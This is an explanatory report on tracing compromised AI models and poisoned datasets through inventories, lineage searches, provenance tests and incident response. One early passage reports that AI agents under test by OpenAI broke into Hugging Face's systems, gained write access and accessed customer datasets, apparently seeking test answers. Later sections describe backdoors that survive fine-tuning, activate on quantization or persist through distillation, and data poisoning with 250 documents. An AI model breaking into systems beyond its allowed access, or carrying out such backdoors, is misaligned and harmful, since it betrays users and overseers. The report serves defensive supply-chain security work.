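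Copies are worth the storage because a team that kept the old files could hash them and compare the results with a hash that HiddenLayer published later, even if nobody had recorded hashes at the time.

### When the hosting site itself is the victim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own systems. Users wanted to know whether the intruders had altered any legitimate models, but nobody had a list of malicious models to search for.

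Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said the company had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The claim about images and packages is stronger, because "verified" implies that each item was checked, while "no evidence" depends on how much the investigators examined and what traces a change would have left. Checking every file across millions of public models would have been a far larger job.

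Forlini reports that Hugging Face followed this with a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected it in the following days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an essay that compares the published accounts, notes that the agents gained write access to some systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change that reached users through its software, but it identified five customer datasets whose contents the agents had accessed. The essay calls such results "bounded findings" and warns that the intruders may have had the access to make a malicious release even if they didn't make one. That warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that they changed a model. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a test.

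Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Replacing a token stops anyone who has stolen it from uploading files as its owner. Publishers could also compare the commits in their repositories with their own copies to look for any they hadn't made. Ordinary users can't use these measures to check whether a downloaded model is intact.

The insurer could check that for itself if it had recorded the SHA-256 hash of each file in its base model in January. After the intrusion, it could download the same commit again, compute the hashes and compare them. Matching hashes would show that the site was still supplying the January files. The insurer should compute these hashes itself rather than rely on the ones the website displays, because an intruder who could replace a file might be able to change those too.

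This check uses the inventory as a list of known good files, so it needs no warning, CVE identifier or list of malicious hashes. However, a model that was already malicious in January would pass.

The agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, but a file altered then could have stayed online afterwards, so the insurer should check everything it downloaded from 11 July onwards. A model first downloaded on 12 July is the hardest to check because the insurer has no earlier hash to compare. It would need a signature or hash that the publisher released outside Hugging Face, or a copy that someone it trusts downloaded before the intrusion.

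## Can an inventory find the models built from a compromised one?

Matching hashes can show that a model hasn't changed, but not whether it was built from a compromised one, because fine-tuning or quantizing a model produces new files with new hashes. To find models built from a compromised one, a team needs to know which models each one was built from, and public models often lack that information. Even when a team finds such a model, it may not be dangerous, because fine-tuning or quantizing may have removed the fault.

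### Following the links

A derived model is one made from another model, usually by fine-tuning, quantizing, merging or distillation. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and distillation trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. A model's lineage is the recorded chain of models and datasets it came from.

A search for derived models takes three steps:

1. Start a list with the compromised model.
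2. Find every record that names a model on the list as a parent, and add those models to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Suppose A is the backdoored `acme/summarizer` and other people have built seven models from it, directly or indirectly. One of these, D, was built from another, B, but D's publisher didn't say so.

| Model | Parent | Method | Does the search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
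| A | None | Compromised original | Starting point |
| B | A | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| C | A | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| D | B (not recorded) | Fine-tuning | No |
| E | D | Quantizing | No |
| F | C and D | Merging | Yes, through C |
| G | D | Distillation | No |
| H | F | Quantizing | Yes, through F |

One missing link hides three of the seven models. The records for E and G are correct, but the search can reach them only through D. F also comes from D, but the search finds it only because its publisher listed C as well. If F's record had listed D alone, the search would have missed F and H too, finding only B and C.

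The insurer can also search upwards, starting at each of its own models and following the parents. If it runs E, this search stops at D without reaching A, but the team can see that D's origin is unknown and treat E as unresolved. The search down from A omits E and doesn't show that a link is missing.

Each link should also include the parent's commit, because if B was built from a clean revision of A, neither B nor the models built from B have the fault. Adapters are simpler, because a system that uses an adapter trained for A normally loads A's weights too.

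### How much of the family tree is on record

Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in its metadata. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models do so, at a time when the site had more than 1.5 million. The rest aren't all gaps, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. But the field is optional and nobody verifies it, as *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out, so some of the links that do exist may be wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one missing or incorrect "critical metadata field", though that covers more than parentage.

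*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that declared links alone form some trees nearly 40 generations deep. Most lines are much shorter. Counting only fine-tuning, the paper found 191,072 links from parent to child, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. IBM's Granite 3.1 spread in a typical way. It had 146 declared descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own.

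When links are missing, a search misses a much larger share of the models further down the chain. If publishers declared nine links out of ten, with the gaps at random, and each model had a single line of descent from the compromised one, a search would find only about 59% (0.9⁵) of the models five links below it. Documentation also gets thinner further down. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's.

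According to Laufer and colleagues, the tag for a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face gives its parent's author and name, which don't identify a commit. The links they collected cover fine-tunes, quantized copies, adapters and merges, but not distillation, so searching them would miss G even if every publisher had filled in the metadata.

A company may also be several steps from the original developer without realizing it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied 851,000 models and described a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. For 2,875 of the most downloaded models, they paid trained annotators to record details such as what each was derived from, because Hugging Face's metadata often omits them. An insurer could record the same details for the few dozen models it uses, but not for every model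 between those and a compromised one.

Generating an AI BOM doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used OWASP's generator to produce records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all the required fields and a purl. The fields they measured include the license, the training datasets and the type of tokenizer, but not the parent model. A record could therefore score well on their measure and still be useless for finding models built from a compromised one.

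### Does the descendant still have the fault?

A lineage search finds models that might have inherited a backdoor. Whether they did depends on how people changed the weights after taking them from the compromised model. Backdoors survived such changes in some experiments but not in others.

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, a common defence that relies on models forgetting earlier training as they learn something new. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes one that lets a model's original developer extract the private data a customer later uses for fine-tuning. The researchers increased the customer's training from one pass over the data to ten, and the extracted text matched the real data more closely with each increase. They attribute this to the trigger being very different from the customer's examples, so the new training had little effect on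 how the model responded to it. The same could easily be true of the insurer's claims assistant, since ordinary claims are unlikely to resemble an attacker's trigger.

Merging can also work either way. Blending a suspicious model with a clean one is another recognized defence, but *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) concerns a fault designed to stay dormant until somebody merges the model. The researchers also tested whether other changes would activate it in an altered version of Llama-3.1-8B, with these results:

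| Version of the model | Attacks that succeeded without the trigger | Attacks that succeeded with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model | 0% | 0% |
| After brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| After quantization to 8-bit numbers | 72.5% | 91.67% |

The parent would have passed a safety test that its quantized copy failed badly. Part of the change was a general loss of safety, since most attacks on the quantized model succeeded even without the trigger. The low figure after fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the fault, which was already dormant and may have stayed that way. The percentages come from one model and a very light round of fine-tuning, so they don't predict what would happen to another model. They do show that a team can't clear a quantized model by testing the original and has to test the version its server loads.

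Distillation seems more likely to remove an ordinary backdoor. The new model learns only from its teacher's outputs, and if nobody includes the trigger in the prompts, those outputs may contain little sign of the planted behaviour. But *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) is about constructing backdoors that survive distillation, so a team can't rely on distillation against a determined attacker.

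None of this gives a general survival rate. The sensible starting assumption is that every descendant is suspect, including those several generations down.

### Why hostile code spreads differently

Code that runs when a program loads a model is separate from the model's weights. If B's maker loads a malicious pickle file from A, the code runs on the maker's machine, but the training program normally saves B's weights to a new file without the code. Someone who loads B is then safe from that code, though a backdoor in A's weights could still be present in B.

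There are two exceptions. First, a maker who copies A's loader script, chat template or tokenizer into B's repository also copies whatever is in it, though a search by hash can find exact copies. Second, the code could have let an attacker take control of the maker's machine and tamper with anything made there.

The team can therefore still use the lineage graph to find out who needs a warning. The makers of A's direct children probably loaded the malicious file. The makers of E or H probably never loaded it, because they worked from other models.

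### Testing parentage when the record is missing

If D's publisher doesn't name a parent, a team can test D by comparing its answers or weights with those of the suspected parent.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. For *T* prompts, the similarity is:

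`μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T`

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test also compares the suspect with control models that aren't its ancestors. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose D and B choose the same token on 1,620 of 3,000 prompts (54%), and the closest control agrees with D on 1,350 (45%). Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If the control had agreed on 53%, the gap could easily have been chance, and the test wouldn't have reported a match.

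The method needs no access to weights or training data. Testers ran it on more than 600 models with 3,000 prompts each. When it had to pick the parent from a set of candidates, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it identified 80–90% of the derived models (recall). When the testers named one suspected parent in advance, as a team responding to a warning would, precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same.

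The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. Testing a medical model requires other medical models as controls, because otherwise shared subject matter may look like shared ancestry. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

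If the team has the weights of both models, it can use a stronger test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary, so if two models are trained separately from random starting points, there is no reason for unit 5 in one to resemble unit 5 in the other. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, the two units usually still resemble each other. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs keep their original order, and calculates the probability that two independent models would match so well.

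The researchers applied this test to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, it identified all 69 that were related. It worked even on Llemma, which was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. But someone can defeat the test by shuffling a model's hidden units, which doesn't affect its outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that lines up the units first. It withstands shuffling and works across different architectures, but it no longer gives an exact probability.

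The tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir compares models without downloading them in full, which would be slow. It reads only 100–300 MB of a model with 7 billion parameters, instead of about 15 GB, and produces a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB. It can also compare a quantized model with its original. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool could therefore find the quantized copy of `acme/summarizer`, which a search by name, commit or hash would miss.

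| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the supposed parent and the controls | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Heavy retraining, poor controls, deliberate disguise |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights, same architecture | All 69 related pairs found | Shuffled units, changed architecture, distillation |
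| Zhu and colleagues, aligned version | Both sets of weights | Scores near zero for all related pairs tested, as intended | Distillation |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the suspect's weights and a fingerprint of each candidate | 13 of 13 parents identified, no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs | Distillation, a changed number of layers, deliberate disguise |

The last result is the least certain, because it comes from the tool's own developers and covers only 15 models. They also tested the tool on merged models whose makers had published the recipe. For one merged model, it estimated each parent's share to within 0.011 of the published value. Such estimates could help with a model like F, if a fingerprint of each likely parent is available.

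Few publishers are likely to disguise a model's weights to hide its parent. Most who leave out the parent probably just didn't fill in the field. Someone who re-uploads a malicious model on purpose does have a reason to disguise the weights, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't design their test for that case.

A more common difficulty is that these tests can fail to distinguish a model's parent from its siblings. Suppose Acme built its summarizer by fine-tuning Llama, and the insurer separately fine-tuned the same version of Llama. Zhu and colleagues' test would correctly show that the two models aren't independent, even though the insurer's model didn't come from Acme's. The team could also compare its model with the original Llama to see whether it more closely resembles that or Acme's model, but the difference may be small. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when two related candidates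 score almost equally, as when a fine-tuned model matches two versions of Mistral-7B.

Other researchers are working on how to tell which models in a family descend from which. *Witness Overlap* (2026) looks at families built on models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild whole trees. The second paper's five test trees have only seven to nine models each, compared with 147 in the Granite family.

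All these tests also need something from the compromised model, which Hugging Face may already have removed. Whoever investigates the model could publish its fingerprint with the warning, or a list of prompts with the model's answers. Other companies could then test their own models without handling the compromised one.

A rented model is harder to check because the customer sees only its answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary text from the rented model, along with the suspected parent's probabilities for each next token. The test assumes that the provider doesn't know which prompts the tester will use, since a provider that did could change the answers to them.

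## Can an inventory find the models trained on a poisoned or withdrawn dataset?

The tests for parentage work because a fine-tuned or quantized model keeps much of its parent's weights. A dataset usually leaves much fainter traces. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, an August 2026 press release, reports MIT research suggesting that for image generators trained on large datasets, the question of whose work went into a picture often has no answer. A security team therefore depends on what the model's developer recorded during training. It can realistically find models that its own company trained and public models whose developers named their data, but rarely any others.

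### Why datasets are harder to track than models

Developers seldom train on a dataset exactly as they downloaded it. They delete duplicates and poor-quality records, sample what is left and mix it with other data. The resulting new dataset often has no name, and it may or may not contain a harmful record from the original.

Some datasets contain only links to the data. LAION-5B, from the German nonprofit LAION, is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Anyone training on it has to download the images from thousands of websites. Two companies that do this a year apart will get different images, because some pages disappear and others change.

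An attacker can take advantage of this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that someone could poison a substantial part of such a dataset at reasonable cost by taking over expired web domains that it links to. It also found that even a temporary harmful edit to a site like Wikipedia could enter the training data if it was online when somebody took a snapshot of the site. Taking over a domain doesn't change the list of links, so a company that recorded only the list's hash would see a match with the genuine version.

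The biggest obstacle is that many developers don't publish what they trained on. LAION (2024), in announcing a revised dataset, names models whose developers don't disclose their training data, how they assembled it, or both. These include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and downloadable ones such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. LAION was arguing for open datasets like its own, but the missing information is a problem for anyone using an inventory.

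A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to list the copyrighted works they used in training. Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that nobody can realistically comply because the information often doesn't exist. His objection is about individual works and their copyright status. A list of dataset names and versions would be much easier to produce and more useful for finding affected models.

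### What a dataset entry has to settle

The CycloneDX and SPDX fields described earlier are enough to tell whether a team used a dataset. After a poisoning, though, the team usually needs to know whether a particular record was in the training data.

Suppose somebody added 400 harmful conversations to "open-helpdesk", the public dataset behind the insurer's adapter, on 3 March, and the maintainers deleted them on 20 April. The insurer had taken part of "open-helpdesk", filtered it and mixed it with its own support chats. How much the team can find out depends on what the engineers wrote down:

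| The entry for the dataset includes | The team can establish |
|---|---|
| Name only | That the adapter's training data came partly from some version of "open-helpdesk" |
| Version and download date | Whether that version contained the harmful conversations |
| Hash of the downloaded files | Whether the insurer's copy is identical to a version named in the warning |
| Filtering steps, with the program that carried them out | Whether the filters would have removed the conversations |
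| Sampling rule and share of the mix | Roughly how many of the 400 reached the adapter |
| ID or hash of every record kept | Exactly which of the 400 reached the adapter |

If the engineers downloaded the dataset in February, the version is enough to answer the question and the team can stop checking. If they downloaded it in March, only the last row gives a definite answer.

A list of record hashes takes little storage. An MD5 hash, an older type that many image databases still use, takes up 16 bytes, so hashes for every image in a dataset the size of LAION-5B would need about 94 GB. The insurer's list would fit in a small file. The engineers should compute the hashes before they clean the text, since cleaning would change the hashes, and keep each record's original ID. For images, they can also use perceptual hashes, which can match a picture after somebody has resized it or saved it again.

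The insurer could instead keep a copy of the training data. But privacy law may limit how long it can do so, and keeping the data may be a crime if they turn out to contain illegal images.

### LAION-5B

Everyone who had used LAION-5B faced that problem. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset for the Stanford Internet Observatory. Outside organizations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers didn't look at the images. They mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares an image's fingerprint with databases of known abuse material, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

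LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, took down the derived datasets it knew of, and urged everyone else to delete their copies or remove the suspected links. Stanford had reported the image addresses to child protection organizations in the United States and Canada. But LAION, which could withdraw the dataset, complains that it heard of the report from journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

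The revised version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. Child protection organizations had given LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, and LAION compared them with hashes of the images behind its own links. It found and removed 2,236 matches without anyone at LAION having to open an illegal image. This is the clearest real example of record-level hashes working, but it was possible only because LAION had computed its hashes in early 2023. It did so in response to the research on poisoning web-scale datasets, to stop anyone from swapping false images into the dataset.

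Besides the 2,236 links, LAION removed links that Human Rights Watch (2024) had reported because they led to personal photos of Australian and Brazilian children. One of the two new versions leaves out about 65 million entries that filters flagged as suspicious, and the other leaves out about 176 million, including most sexual content.

Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the entries missing from the new one. To avoid revealing the illegal links, LAION removed them along with millions of harmless ones. Even in the version with fewer removals, only about one in 29,000 removed entries is a suspected link. A laboratory can clean its copy this way, but it can't find out whether its model trained on any of the abuse images.

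The images a company has also depend on when it downloaded them. LAION thinks around 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead when Stanford checked them in December 2023. A company that downloaded the images a year earlier could have received pictures that later went offline.

### What happened to the models

Like Stable Diffusion, the image generator Midjourney used LAION's data, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. LAION itself used its datasets for openCLIP, a family of models that connect images with text.

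Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said it hosted only filtered versions and that its filters kept unsafe images from reaching the models. But according to TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation*, an older version, which Stability AI says it didn't release, was still part of other applications. The Stanford report called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said so many people had the model on their own machines that "we can't take that back." LAION later issued a clean dataset, but this didn't change those copies.

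In December 2023, an inventory would have worked well for a company running the old Stable Diffusion. The model was publicly known to have been trained on LAION data, so the inventory only had to list its name. For a fine-tuned copy under a different name, the inventory would also have had to record which model it was derived from. A company whose supplier hadn't disclosed its training data would not have been able to find the link to LAION.

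### Face datasets that stayed in use

The most thorough study of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn is *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which followed three datasets of images of faces and people. Their creators had withdrawn two of them in April 2019 after criticism of how the images were collected. These were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus.

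The researchers first listed every derivative they could find, including altered copies and models trained on the data. They then collected the papers that cited a dataset or one of its derivatives. They read roughly a fifth of the papers collected for the two withdrawn datasets to see which had used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
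| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories still offering models trained on the data | 20 | 0 |

If the sample is representative, researchers used the two datasets roughly 270 and 365 times in 2020, the year after the withdrawal. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post about the research by the same three authors, reports at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal. These figures are likely too low, because the authors kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list and knew of no systematic way to find them all.

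Most of the later use was through derivatives. DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images made from the videos, was much more popular than DukeMTMC itself. A team that searched its records only for the original name would have missed most of the models trained on this data, unless each derivative's entry named its source.

Names were unreliable as well. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier, and five had no name. The researchers couldn't identify the dataset in 42 of 446 citations.

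MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were also withdrawn without anything resembling an advisory. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website then showed filler text. DukeMTMC's page stopped loading. A researcher who already had a copy might never have learned that anything was wrong. Both pages had also held the license, so the terms of use were no longer officially available.

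The study shows how hard it is to reconstruct a dataset's use from public sources. It covers academic papers and ends in 2020, so it can't show how companies behave or how well a modern inventory would work.

Withdrawing a dataset can make an investigation harder. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which audited an earlier LAION dataset and found serious problems, argued against withdrawing it, partly because researchers have difficulty getting access to withdrawn datasets. Few people would apply that argument to abuse images. But investigators need a copy of a poisoned dataset to find what the attacker planted, so the maintainers should keep one under restricted access after they take down the public version.

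### More recent withdrawals

In October 2025 the same thing happened on a smaller scale with NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the Centre found nearly 680 images it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from the download site.

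The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images directly and 29 had relied on them indirectly, through the trained classifier or model. The researchers behind those 29 may never have downloaded an image, in which case searching their disks for the dataset would find nothing.

The Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN had a large Dutch-language dataset taken offline because it contained illegal copies of tens of thousands of books. According to Tweakers' *Brein haalt illegale Nederlandstalige dataset voor trainen AI-modellen offline*, the dataset's maker has reportedly told BREIN who received it, and BREIN is now looking for the models trained on it. Such a list of recipients is unusual, and it lets BREIN start its search even if none of them keeps an inventory.

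A dataset on Kaggle contained all seven Harry Potter books, and its uploader had mistakenly marked it as public domain. He deleted it in early 2026 after a journalist contacted him, but by then people had downloaded it about 10,000 times, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft deleted a blog promoting AI trained on pirated Harry Potter books*. Those people have no list to check their copies against, as users of Re-LAION-5B do.

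In all these cases, the maintainers or hosts removed material because it was illegal, private or copied without permission, and none is a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning. The closest example in recent reports is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research that found a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to reproduce propaganda, and later research in which popular chatbots cited websites associated with it. A useful warning about the network would list web domains rather than a dataset name. To check for them, a developer would need the source address of every page in the training data.

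### How small a poisoned share can be

A developer who fills in an AI BOM by hand will naturally list the largest sources first and may stop there. Research on poisoning suggests it is unsafe to leave out the smaller sources.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Just 250 of these documents were enough at every size they tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack didn't work.

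In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the developer of such a model listed only the sources that supplied at least 0.1% of the text, the record could omit a source over 600 times as large as all the poisoned documents together.

A small percentage in a dataset entry is therefore no reason to ignore a match. The sampling rule is more informative. If a developer took a random tenth of a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents, the model would have trained on about 25 of them, well below the number that failed in these experiments. The team could reasonably investigate that model later than one trained on the whole dataset, but it shouldn't dismiss the match, because a different backdoor might need fewer documents and another source might contain more poisoned ones.

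The experiments are limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to measure, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. But when Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

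TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* notes that commercial developers filter their data, which makes poisoning harder in practice, but that specialized models, such as those in hospitals and banks, often train on narrower data with fewer checks. The insurer's adapter is one of these specialized models.

If the 250 documents are ordinary web pages, the dataset to search for may be Common Crawl, the public web archive from which LAION took its links. So many models would match "Common Crawl" that the search would be almost useless to the team, so each entry must give at least the snapshot date, and preferably the pages the developer kept.

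### What can follow a match

Some faults in a dataset can be dealt with without finding the models trained on it. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the security firm Truffle Security found 221,303 working passwords and access keys in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. Once the owner of a key cancels it, the key is useless in every copy of the dataset and every model that might repeat it.

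Poisoned examples can't be cancelled like that. If the insurer's records show that its adapter was trained on some of the 400 harmful conversations, the team can withdraw the adapter, filter the dataset, test the adapter or train a new one.

Withdrawing the adapter stops the insurer's own use of it. Filtering "open-helpdesk" makes the dataset safer for training the next model but doesn't change the current one. Testing is more promising than it was for the backdoored `acme/summarizer`, because the team can read the planted conversations and may be able to identify the trigger and try it on the adapter.

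The insurer can afford to train a new adapter on the remaining data. If the affected model is a base model that somebody else trained, the insurer would have to switch to another model or wait for the developer to retrain it.

Even complete retraining can fail if the investigators haven't found all the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. Retraining without the known bad examples didn't remove the harm, even when the researchers knew 80% of them, because the rest were still in the data. For the insurer, a warning that identifies 320 of the 400 conversations might not be enough. If the team knows when the attack began, going back to the February version of "open-helpdesk" would be safer than deleting only the listed conversations.

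### Can a model unlearn the data?

Because retraining a large model is expensive, researchers have tried to adjust finished models so that they behave as if they had never seen certain examples. This is called machine unlearning. The developer needs to know which examples to target, so unlearning depends on the same detailed records as the search for affected models.

Unlearning has so far had discouraging results on poisoned data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that unlearning methods show some signs of being useful but are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. It also warns that narrow evaluations can create a false sense of confidence.

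*MUBox* (2025) compared methods for removing the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers, assuming that the owner had already identified that data. It found that success depended heavily on the type of poisoning and the test conditions. One method kept the classifier accurate when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when it had to remove 5,000.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* found one encouraging exception, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parts of a model most closely connected with the unwanted examples. It could remove one common image backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated data, whereas retraining had failed even when they knew far more of it. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

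If this worked for language models, it would be useful in a real incident, because investigators rarely find every poisoned record. But the success was against a particular kind of backdoor, and the broader tests give little reason to expect it elsewhere. After unlearning, the insurer would still have to test the adapter with the known trigger. Retraining an adapter costs so little that the insurer would save little by unlearning instead. The developer of a base model would save the most, but the evidence that unlearning works is weakest for base models.

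## How does a response team use the inventory, and what else does it need?

An inventory gives a response team its first list of affected systems. The list will usually be incomplete, and it won't show whether harmful code ran or what output a backdoored model has already produced. To find that out, the team needs logs, copies of old files and scans of running machines. It also needs people who are authorized to shut down affected systems.

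### How many copies would a search find?

The numbers in this exercise are invented. A large company has 200 AI deployments, and 12 of them run a compromised checkpoint. The inventory has records for 80% of the deployments, and 70% of those records include a commit or a hash. A warning gives the repository's name, the harmful commit and the hashes of the weights. The team can expect to find about 7 of the 12:

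`12 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 6.7`

About half of the five or so it misses have no record, and the rest have a record without a commit or a hash.

The calculation assumes that the 12 affected deployments are as well documented as the other 188. They could easily be worse documented, because a team that tries out a stranger's model on a spare machine is less likely to register it. If both rates were only 50% for these 12, the search would find 3 of them.

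Suppose also that 30 of the 200 deployments run clean revisions of the same repository, and that every record has the repository's original name. The table gives the average result of each approach.

| What the team does | Affected deployments found (of 12) | Clean deployments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by commit or hash | 6.7 | 0 |
| Registers every deployment first, then runs the same search | 8.4 | 0 |
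| Adds a commit or hash to every existing record first, then runs the same search | 9.6 | 0 |
| Searches by name alone | 9.6 | 24 |
| Searches by commit or hash, then by name among the records that have neither | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Searches by commit or hash, and scans the machines behind 75% of all deployments for the file | 10.7 | 0 |

Completing the identifiers helps more than registering the missing deployments, because its rate, 70%, is the lower of the two. It is also easier, since a program can compute hashes on systems the company already knows about, while someone has to search for unregistered ones. But the scan of running machines finds the most, about four of the five that the first search missed, because it also reaches unregistered systems. With both the scan and complete identifiers, the team would find 11.4 of the 12.

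A search by name alone flags about 34 systems, 24 of which are unaffected. If the team searches by commit or hash first, it has only about ten name matches left to check by hand, three of which are affected. The order matters because false alarms can cause damage. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organizations that can't establish the scope of an AI incident may resort to "excessive system-wide suspention".

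The averages also don't show how unlikely the team is to find every deployment. With the original records, the chance of finding all 12 is about one in a thousand (0.56¹²). Even if both rates rose to 99%, the team would still miss at least one deployment about one time in five. It therefore can't close an incident based on an inventory search alone.

### After a match

Suppose the search finds `acme/summarizer`, the backdoored model, under the insurer's claims assistant. The team then has six tasks, and the inventory helps much more with some than with others.

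| Step | What the inventory supplies | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the system | The machines, and the applications that depend on the model | Someone with authority to stop the service |
| Preserve the files | Names and hashes, to confirm that the team copied the right files | Storage, and access to the running machine |
| Replace credentials, if code ran | Little | Logs of what ran, and a list of the keys and passwords within its reach |
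| Roll back or replace the model | The last version without the harmful checkpoint | A saved copy of that version, and tests |
| Check past outputs, if behaviour was altered | The dates when the model was in service | Stored prompts and answers |
| Tell customers | The product versions that contain the model | A list of who received which version |

The first two steps can conflict. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises teams to make forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containing an incident. That is sensible for a backdoored summarizer, but if a loader script may still be stealing passwords, the team shouldn't wait for 100 GB of weights to copy. It can cut the machine's network connection first, which stops the theft and leaves the files as they are. The team should avoid restarting the machine, because a server that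 downloads its model at startup could overwrite the evidence with a newer revision.

Rolling back is safe only if the older version predates the harm. The insurer can check this in its old bills of materials if they include commits and dates. Moving to a different base model takes longer because the engineers would have to retrain each adapter that depends on the current one. They can identify those adapters from the inventory's dependency links. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends testing the replacement's performance and safety before it goes fully live, then monitoring it more closely for a period.

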